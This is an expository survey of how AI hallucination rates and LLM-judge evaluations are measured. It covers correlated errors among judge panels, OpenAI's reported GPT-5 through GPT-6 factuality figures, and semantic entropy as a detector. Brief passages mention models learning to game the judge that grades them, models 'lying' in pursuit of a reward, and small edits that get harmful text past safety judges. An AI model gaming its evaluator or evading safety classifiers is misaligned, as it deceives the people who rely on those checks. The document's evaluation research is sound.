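Human raters can also fail to apply the definition they are given. In most summarization benchmarks, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported. Under the strict rule, a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0. Averaging the sentence scores gives 0.67, and a busy reader may call the summary faithful.

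The benchmarks had one human label per summary, so Zhang and colleagues asked five LLM judges to rate each sentence. They combined each judge's ratings by taking either the lowest or the mean, and checked which correlated better with the human label. The mean did better for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, a large hallucination benchmark, the best judge's ratings correlated with the human labels at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the lowest.

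Noisy judges could also produce this pattern, because one mistaken flag changes the lowest rating completely but the mean only a little, which makes the mean look better. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors that would take, then checked 492 sentences by hand. Every judge's error rate was below that limit wherever one applied.

In the four benchmarks, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. A reviewer examined 78 sentences from these summaries that all five judges had flagged, and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that some of the human labels were wrong. A judge that matched those labels perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and a stricter and better judge would score lower on agreement.

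Agreement can also rise because people see the judge's answer. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to label whether chatbot responses expressed or reinforced a social stereotype. Three authors first labeled 125 responses independently. Their majority label matched the judge's for 79% of the responses, with a kappa of only 0.31 (most responses were unbiased). They then saw the judge's label and reasons for the responses on which they had disagreed with it, and said whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97% and kappa to 0.91.

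The second phase reopened only the disagreements, so agreement could hardly fall. It also had no control condition, and the annotators might have accepted the opposite label too if they had seen it with an equally fluent explanation. Hida and colleagues say the second set of figures is not an independent measure of agreement and use it only to describe ambiguous cases. The 79% figure is therefore the one to cite as evidence for the judge, not the 97%.

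### Judges that make the same mistakes

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several and take a vote. Voting works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. If they don't, the votes contain less information than their number suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

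Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges would be equivalent to a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

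The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates, but whose errors were independent, would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the 100 people disagreed, and a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a large minority. But the level of disagreement about each pair explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

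Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that stronger judges can be even less independent. Their judges chose the better of two responses, and this table compares four groups of them on the same 400 pairs:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight (five models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
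| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The models in the third row come from three companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause, but wrong reference labels could be part of it, because accurate judges will all appear to err on an item whose label is wrong. When a judge is right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels per hundred could account for a large share of its apparent errors.

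The table also shows that the effective number does not measure accuracy. The least independent group had the best majority vote because each of its members was good. Other studies differ on whether voting helps. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product data, had an effective number of 2.6, but together they beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

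Models also make the same errors when they answer test questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

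Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, an analyst may treat the 1,000 votes as independent observations, even though there are only 100 pairs. In one set of tests by Hossain and colleagues, this method found a significant difference between good and bad responses in 79% of samples, while the correct method found one in 52%. The gap varied by task, and the two methods almost always agreed for mathematics.

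Low agreement among judges is also a problem. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked three models to label medical advice, for instance by whether it told the patient to see a doctor. Average kappa was 0.118. On one rare label the models agreed on 96% to 98% of answers, yet two of the three kappas were zero. The choice of judge could reverse a finding. One judge's labels showed that patients who gave few details were told to seek care more often than patients who gave many, while another's showed the opposite. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This would expose a finding that depends on one judge, but not a mistake that all the judges share.

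### The case against judges and the case for agreement

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before anyone had properly tested their validity. The position paper questions four common assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale and are cheap.

Early studies tested whether AI judges could stand in for people by correlating their scores with human ratings, a form of convergent validity. This works only if the human ratings are valid, and researchers have often collected them with vague instructions and undefined criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5 by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical.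 Later studies had judges score one summary at a time, or choose between two, on different scales and often with a different definition of fluency or none. One prompt called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Correlating the judges' scores with the original ratings therefore compares answers to different questions.

On capability, they cite evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that small changes to harmful texts made some safety judges classify up to 100% of them as harmless. On scale, they note that judges tend to favor text from their own model family, and that developers use judges in training as well as in testing. A model may then learn to produce whatever scores well with the judge that will later grade it. On cost, they argue that a low price per label leaves out energy use and the lost income of people who used to do the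 labeling.

Many of the experiments the paper reviews used models that are now out of date. Its point about human ratings will last longer, but it also weakens the case against LLM judges, because a judge that disagrees with poor human ratings may be right, as the judges in the *Averaging Bias* study often were. Chehbouni and colleagues say that LLM judges can be valuable if researchers use them carefully.

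Agreement between raters can be strong evidence that they are right, but its strength depends on how independent their errors are, which the agreement figure doesn't measure. Suppose 20% of answers are hallucinated, and each of two raters flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the sound ones. If one rater flags an answer, the chance that it is hallucinated is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.008), or 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 67%.

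Expertise helps because experts are less likely to rely on a crude cue such as length. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked three LLM judges. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. Such agreement is much better support for a judge than agreement with another model, although experts can also share a mistaken view.

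Agreement between raters means most when they can look up the answer. The human raters in *Beyond Case Law* had the official answer and the relevant legal texts, and reached a kappa of 0.88 even though the task did not require them to be legal specialists. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on AI agents. Caban and three language models checked whether each paper reported any agreement statistic that corrects for chance, and they agreed well (0.834, where 1 is perfect) that 26 did not. They agreed less on the harder question of whether each paper's statistic suited its design, with the four raters' estimates of the share with a problem ranging from 61% to 84%.

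Giving judges a source to check against helps only if the check answers the right question. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests translation by having a model translate an English text into another language and back. Judges then compare the two English versions, which is easier to get right because they need not know the other language as well as the tested model does. But the paper acknowledges the old objection that a faithful round trip does not guarantee that the translation into the other language was good. Caban makes a similar point about testing agents on simulated customers, where perfect agreement about the transcripts is just "agreement on distortion" if the simulation is unrealistic.

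### Tests that go further

The most direct way to test an AI judge is to give it items whose correct labels are known. Ravideshik and Kejriwal did this with 500 record pairs in each test condition. When the judges could see the alignment system's decision, their AUROC for telling correct decisions from incorrect ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and on two of the three datasets it never exceeded 0.53. The comparison with human scores had largely missed this weakness, because the same three judges' scores correlated well with Ravideshik and Kejriwal's own.

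A known-answer test can also be very simple. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Raters could have agreed perfectly on which runs passed without noticing the problem.

Known answers are often unavailable for free text, but evaluators can create them by planting errors. They take checked answers, change a date or a dose in half of them, and see whether the judge flags the altered half more often. The rater in the earlier example flagged 30% of the hallucinated answers and 17.5% of the sound ones. If that difference came only from length, it would disappear when the planted errors left the length unchanged. The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a judge that notices a changed date may still miss an invented court case.

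Evaluators can also control directly for surface cues such as length. Suppose all 200 of the rater's flags were among the 300 longest answers, and 90 of those 300 were hallucinated. Picking 200 of the 300 at random would give about 60 correct flags, the same as the rater's total, so the rater would be no better at detecting hallucinations than length alone.

Another way to find such cues is to remove them and see whether scores change. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal hid the names in matching pairs of medical records, scores fell by more than two points for 61% to 69% of the pairs in most conditions. Shuffling the order of the information had this effect on at most 8%, so the judges were relying heavily on the names. This can be reasonable, since names are real evidence that two records match, but it could lead to errors when different things have similar names.

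The opposite check is to change something that should matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges with controlled edits to sentences, including edits to the words that make a claim stronger or weaker. Ravideshik and Kejriwal also switched the system's decision from match to non-match or the reverse, and the judges' scores moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of cases. The judges were scoring whether the displayed decision was correct, so a good judge should change its score when the decision changes. Only the direction of the change can separate good judgment from bias, and the directions were mixed.

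When people can check some of the items, they can use those labels to correct the judges' results on the rest. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses human labels on a subset to correct for the judge's bias in the final comparison. The correction recovered much of the precision of labeling everything by hand. Both methods depend on the trusted labels being right, so a few carefully checked labels are more useful here than many quick ones.

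Finally, researchers can test whether a judge's scores predict what happens later. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes this for fields such as medicine and lending. A judge would score how well an AI recommendation fits the evidence and the institution's policy, and researchers would check whether low scores go with bad outcomes. The paper reports only that a judge gave the same scores on two runs, and it leaves the outcome tests for future work. Those tests will be difficult because experts may reject the recommendations that score worst, and researchers can't observe how rejected recommendations would have turned out. Scores that predicted loan defaults or medical complications would still give a judge support that agreement between raters cannot provide.

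## OpenAI's hallucination rates for GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI uses an LLM judge to measure how often its models get facts wrong. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the testing of its models, covers the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that the hallucination rate was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3.

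### How OpenAI counted errors

OpenAI measured hallucination rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web, as they can by default in ChatGPT. An AI grader, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and identified major and minor errors. The hallucination rate is the percentage of factual claims with a major or minor error. OpenAI also reported the percentage of answers with at least one major error. Any factual error counts as a hallucination here, including a false statement that the model copied from an unreliable website.

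The card doesn't include this grader's instructions or define "major" and "minor". It does include instructions for a related test on public questions, which o3 graded. One copy of o3 listed the relevant claims in an answer as separate sentences. Other copies took the claims in batches of ten, ran up to three web searches for each claim, and marked it true, false or unsure.

The way a grader divides an answer into claims affects the rate. In the example that OpenAI gave o3, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served from 2009 to 2017. If only the dates were wrong, the error rate would be 17% by claim, 50% by sentence or 100% by answer.

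### The comparison with human raters

To validate the main grader, OpenAI had people independently judge whether claims the grader had extracted were factual. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which it took as support for using the grader.

This comparison tested only the grader's verdicts. If the grader left a false statement off its list of claims, no rater judged it, and it counted as neither an error nor a disagreement.

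OpenAI doesn't report how many claims the raters judged, how it chose them, or a kappa statistic. How it chose them matters because 75% agreement is oddly low for claims that are mostly true. Two raters who each flagged 10% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time. If the grader found at least as many errors as the raters did, as OpenAI's account suggests, then only the grader flagged the claim in at least half of the disagreements, or at least 12.5% of the sample. That is a larger share than the grader flagged in total for either GPT-5 model.

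OpenAI may have deliberately chosen a sample with many errors, or the raters may have been able to answer "unsure". Using a sample with many errors is a sensible way to test a grader, but the resulting agreement rate would not apply to ordinary answers. Such a sample would also change how much of the 75% agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.50 if the grader and the raters each flagged half of the claims, and 0.22 if they each flagged a fifth.

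OpenAI's explanation of the disagreements is plausible. A grader that searches the web for evidence may well catch errors that a hurried person misses, and in the *Averaging Bias* study AI judges were often right where human labels were wrong. But inspecting only the disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the grader and the raters share. Even if every agreement was correct and the grader was right in two-thirds of the disagreements, it would have misjudged about 8% of the claims in the sample, close to the hallucination rate it found for gpt-5-main.

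### Three ways to count the same improvement

A chart in the card gives the results behind the percentages, which OpenAI labels as factuality on ChatGPT traffic:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

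Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had 26% fewer errors per claim, but 44% fewer of its answers contained a major error. The table also allows an estimate of the number of errors per answer. If every claim is either correct or incorrect, then:

errors per answer = correct claims per answer × error rate / (1 − error rate)

For GPT-4o this gives 6.8 × 0.129 / 0.871, or about 1.01 errors per answer. For gpt-5-main it gives 5.9 × 0.096 / 0.904, or about 0.63, which is 38% lower. Errors per answer fell by more than the hallucination rate, which fell 26%, because gpt-5-main made about 16% fewer claims per answer. Its answers also contained 13% fewer correct claims.

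Shorter answers also lower the share of answers with a major error, even if the model is no more accurate. If 2% of claims contained a major error, independently of one another, about 14.6% of answers with 7.8 claims would contain at least one, compared with 12.3% of answers with 6.5 claims. Those lengths are roughly the averages for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, so shorter answers may explain some of the 44% reduction, but probably not most of it.

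All three reductions are legitimate if the writer names what was counted. OpenAI's launch announcement was less precise. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes it as saying that GPT-5's answers are "~45% less likely to contain a factual error" than GPT-4o's. That figure seems to be the 44% from the card, which counts only major errors. The announcement did mention that web search was on and that the prompts represented ChatGPT traffic.

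OpenAI also doesn't report how many conversations it used, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. If it had tested each model on 1,000 conversations, the nine-point difference in the share of answers with a major error would have a 95% margin of error of about three points. With 100 conversations, the margin would be about ten points, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

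A grader can miss errors and can flag correct claims. Its sensitivity is the share of incorrect claims that it flags (another name for recall), and its specificity is the share of correct claims that it leaves unflagged. The measured rate combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

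true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. OpenAI's card doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so the values below are illustrative and assume a sensitivity of 0.90 for both models.

| Specificity | True rate, GPT-4o | True rate, gpt-5-main | Reduction |
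|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 14.3% | 10.7% | 26% |
| 0.97 | 11.4% | 7.6% | 33% |
| 0.92 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 67% |

For example, with a specificity of 0.97, GPT-4o's true rate is (0.129 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 11.4%. The reduction grows as specificity falls because false alarms add a similar amount to both measured rates, which shrinks the relative difference between them. Sensitivity doesn't affect the reduction as long as it is the same for both models.

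The results for gpt-5-thinking limit how large this effect can be. A grader with a specificity of 0.92 would flag 8% of a model's correct claims, but this grader flagged only 4.5% of all gpt-5-thinking's claims. If it is equally accurate on every model, its specificity must be at least about 0.955. Apart from sampling error, the true reduction for gpt-5-main would then be between 26% and 39%, with OpenAI's figure at the low end.

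However, the grader may not be equally accurate on every model. Suppose gpt-5-main and GPT-4o both have a true error rate of 7.6%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. A specificity of 0.97 on gpt-5-main and 0.934 on GPT-4o would produce the published 9.6% and 12.9%. The whole apparent improvement could therefore come from a difference of less than four percentage points in how often the grader marks correct claims as correct.

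Lower sensitivity to gpt-5-main's errors could also produce the published rates. This would happen if both models had a true error rate of 11.4% and the grader caught 90% of GPT-4o's errors but only 61% of gpt-5-main's. The grader might miss more of gpt-5-main's errors if they were subtler, or if it were more prone to the same factual mistakes as gpt-5-main. The card doesn't identify the grader, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely it is related to either model.

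Differences in grading are much less likely to explain the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3. If the grader had a specificity of 0.97 on both models and caught 90% of o3's errors, it would have to catch only about 16% of gpt-5-thinking's errors for the two models to have the same true error rate. Such a large difference is possible but would be surprising.

OpenAI could settle the matter by having careful human checkers verify a random sample of claims from each model, including claims that the grader passed. The checkers would need about 1,100 correct claims per model to estimate a specificity near 0.97 to within one percentage point, and more if claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

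### Other measures with the same name

On SimpleQA, another test in the same card, gpt-5-main had a hallucination rate of 47%. SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The 9.6% and the 47% can both be correct, because the 9.6% is a share of claims in ordinary conversations and the 47% is a share of quiz questions.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) used only SimpleQA to measure hallucination in an update to ChatGPT's default model. The hallucination rate rose from 49% for the August version to 52% for the October version, while accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. The October figures are the same as GPT-4o's in the original card, so a reader who saw only SimpleQA might conclude that the default model was no more factual than before GPT-5.

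The GPT-5 card describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the published rates are percentages of all questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the full breakdown for two small models. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%.

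The hallucination rate fell by 65%, from 75% to 26%. Among the questions that each model attempted, it fell from 76% to 54%, a reduction of less than 30%, so the newer model's answers were still wrong more often than right. Most of the improvement came from the newer model declining to answer more questions, which is useful because a user is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a false answer.

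Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, publishes another well-known hallucination rate. It gives models documents to summarize, and a detector checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. If a document gives the wrong year for a battle and the summary repeats it, Vectara's method should count the summary as consistent, while OpenAI's grader should count an error. If the model gives the correct year instead, from its own knowledge, Vectara's method should count an error and OpenAI's grader should not.

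| Measure | What counts as a hallucination | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-style test | A claim in which an AI grader with web access finds an error | Factual claims |
| SimpleQA | An answer that is wrong | All questions, including those the model declines |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A summary that the supplied document does not fully support | Summaries |

A low hallucination rate on one of these tests is weak evidence of a low rate on another. The last one matters most to someone choosing a model to summarize contracts, while SimpleQA matters more to someone who uses a chatbot to look up facts without web search.

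The choice of questions can change the result even when the kind of measure stays the same. OpenAI also tested its models on FActScore, where they write biographies of notable people. Without web browsing, gpt-5-main appears to have done slightly worse than GPT-4o, with errors in 6.9% of its claims compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's chart. gpt-5-thinking still did better than o3, with less than a fifth as many errors.

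Rates from different system cards may not be comparable either. AIgazine, a news site, reports that in OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Thinking had an incorrect-claim rate of about 1.1%, compared with 4.5% in August 2025. Yet the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Because the two measures moved so far in opposite directions, OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the model itself, so only rates within one card can safely be compared.

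### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

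This wording specifies the older model, the type of prompt and the unit of counting, but the text does not give the actual rates. A hospital would want to know them, because a reduction of 52.5% could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the test used three sets of prompts: a primary set representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the flagged conversations, and the high-stakes prompts. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult cases and that the rates do not reflect how often the model hallucinates in normal use. The announcement's text gives percentages only for the flagged and high-stakes sets, so its headline figures come from the less typical prompts.

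Testing on flagged conversations can exaggerate the improvement as well as the error rates, which this warning doesn't cover. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, their errors are unrelated, and they always give the same answer to the same question. On only the questions that the older model got wrong, it will have an error rate of 100% and the newer one about 10%, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's set is less extreme, since it includes complaints about several earlier models and a model may answer differently the second time. Still, some of the 37.3% may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

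OpenAI again used an AI grader with web access, but its section on hallucinations reports no comparison with human raters. The 75% agreement from August 2025 can't be used instead, because these prompts are harder and the grader may have changed.

### GPT-6

OpenAI tested the factuality of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often an answer contained any error and how often the model repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI found that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. It reported similar improvements for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

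Measuring how often a model repeats flagged errors is useful because it shows whether OpenAI has fixed known problems. But the comparison favors any new model over the models that made the errors. The card warns readers not to treat the error rates as rates in normal use, but its section on hallucinations does not describe the grader or any human validation.

The hallucination rate that the press reported for Astra seems to cover only false claims about the model's own capabilities. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen to 4.2%, from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, these figures are in a table of alignment results, not with the tests of knowledge. The text nearby describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe what it could do. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, this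 is probably the same evaluation. If so, a model could do very well on it and still get other facts wrong, such as historical dates.

OpenAI also changed the published rates twice. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original numbers. Astra's reduction relative to Sol therefore went from 66% to 79% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, test setup and run. That could explain the changes, and the difference between the models was much larger than the variation. But a rate that can move from 4.2% to 2% should come with a margin of error. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about this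 benchmark and did not even give the number of test items.

### The claim that the evidence supports

The August 2025 result is still the best documented of these. It supports the conclusion that gpt-5-thinking made fewer factual errors than o3 in ChatGPT-style conversations, because the grader would have to judge the two models very differently to produce that gap without a real difference. The smaller improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is likely but less certain. A report that covers both comparisons could say: "In OpenAI's own test on typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, an AI grader found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims, compared with 12.7% of o3's, and in 9.6% of gpt-5-main's, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's; human raters agreed with the grader on about 75% of the claims they checked."

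## Semantic entropy, a detector for one kind of hallucination

Semantic entropy, a detector that Oxford researchers published in *Nature*, has a model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The idea is that a model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one next time. Unlike OpenAI's grader, which looks up each claim on the web, this method doesn't look anything up.

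*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem than its title suggests. The method is meant to detect confabulations, which are claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to initialize the random choice of words. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

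They exclude three other kinds of error that can look the same to a user: consistent mistakes learned from bad training data (such as common misconceptions), "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They also write that the method "does not guarantee factuality". In a news release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that if a model makes consistent mistakes, "this new method won't catch that". The abstract discloses the narrower scope by calling confabulations a subset of hallucinations, but many people will see only the title.

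### From ten answers to one number

First, the model answers a question several times (ten in the main tests), with enough randomness that its answers can differ. An algorithm then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge this in the context of the question, where "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing. The last step is to compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are over the groups:

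semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version computes p(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. It performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who composed the music for the film *The Mission*. Four answers name James Horner, three Hans Zimmer, two John Williams and one Ennio Morricone, who is the right composer. The simpler version gives:

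−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

Semantic entropy for ten answers is highest, at ln 10 or 2.30, when they all differ in meaning. Without the grouping step, ten different ways of saying "Morricone" would also score 2.30.

Now suppose someone asks what sport Masahito Noto plays, and all ten answers are "baseball". The answers form one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Noto plays football, but ten answers of "football" would also have scored 0, so no threshold can separate the false answer from the true one. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which a model answered "baseball" to this question three times out of three.

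The score is also computed for each question, not for each answer, so in the first example the one correct answer gets the same 1.28 as the nine wrong ones.

Mistakes in grouping can raise or lower the score. In one test, the algorithm put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the research group OATML, describes the opposite mistake. When a model was asked what encephalitis inflames, its answers included "brain" and "central nervous system", and the algorithm treated them as the same. According to the post, the method takes very roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

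### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Each model also gave one answer to each question with little randomness, and GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

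Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about 79% of the time. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, ordinary entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The improvement over these methods was similar across the three model families.

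However, these tests labelled answers only as right or wrong, so the 0.790 measures how well the method predicts wrong answers of every kind, including the consistent ones that it can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, which is reasonable because removing the consistent errors should raise the score. But a test on confabulations alone would be partly circular, because confabulations are defined by variation between answers, which is also what the method measures.

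They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier even though the classifier could also detect other kinds of error. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been poor at detecting errors of any kind.

A second test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. The researchers split these into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and then answered each three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. This method had a higher AUROC than two simpler ones, but the result is less secure than the main one because the test covered only 21 people.

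### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors that the *Nature* paper set aside. For each question that a model had got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the answers varied in meaning. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, which gives them higher semantic entropy than a repeated mistake.

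Much of this gap arises because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, and a detector that looks for disagreement is bound to do badly on those. Their results on how often each kind of error occurs are more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors.

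An overall AUROC can hide this because it averages over all the wrong answers. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If 24% of the errors are self-consistent, its overall score will be 0.79. If half are, it will be about 0.68, even though the detector has not changed.

The frequency of repeated errors depends on the model and on the definition. Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers per question and counted an error as consistent if at least two matched. By this looser standard, 59% to 77% of errors were consistent in three of their four models, but only 16% to 30% in the fourth. The same question could produce a repeated error in one model and scattered errors in another.

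Darshan and colleagues also recognized the circularity and looked for a signal that didn't involve comparing samples. Two of their models write by gradually filling in masked words, so the researchers could record when each word of a single answer became fixed and how confident the model was. Consistent errors were still harder to detect, although the difference was statistically significant in only four of six tests. These errors were partly detectable, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

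Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, found a milder effect. On questions that a model answered consistently, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, which in two of six settings was no worse than on all questions. The answers to some of these questions must still have varied, because a detector that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

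Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it more likely to repeat the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, whether they were right or wrong. A different way of grouping answers raised this to 79%. In a comparison on Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% before assistant training and 28.5% after. But it was only 5.5% and 1.0% for assistant models from two other families, so the effect varies widely.

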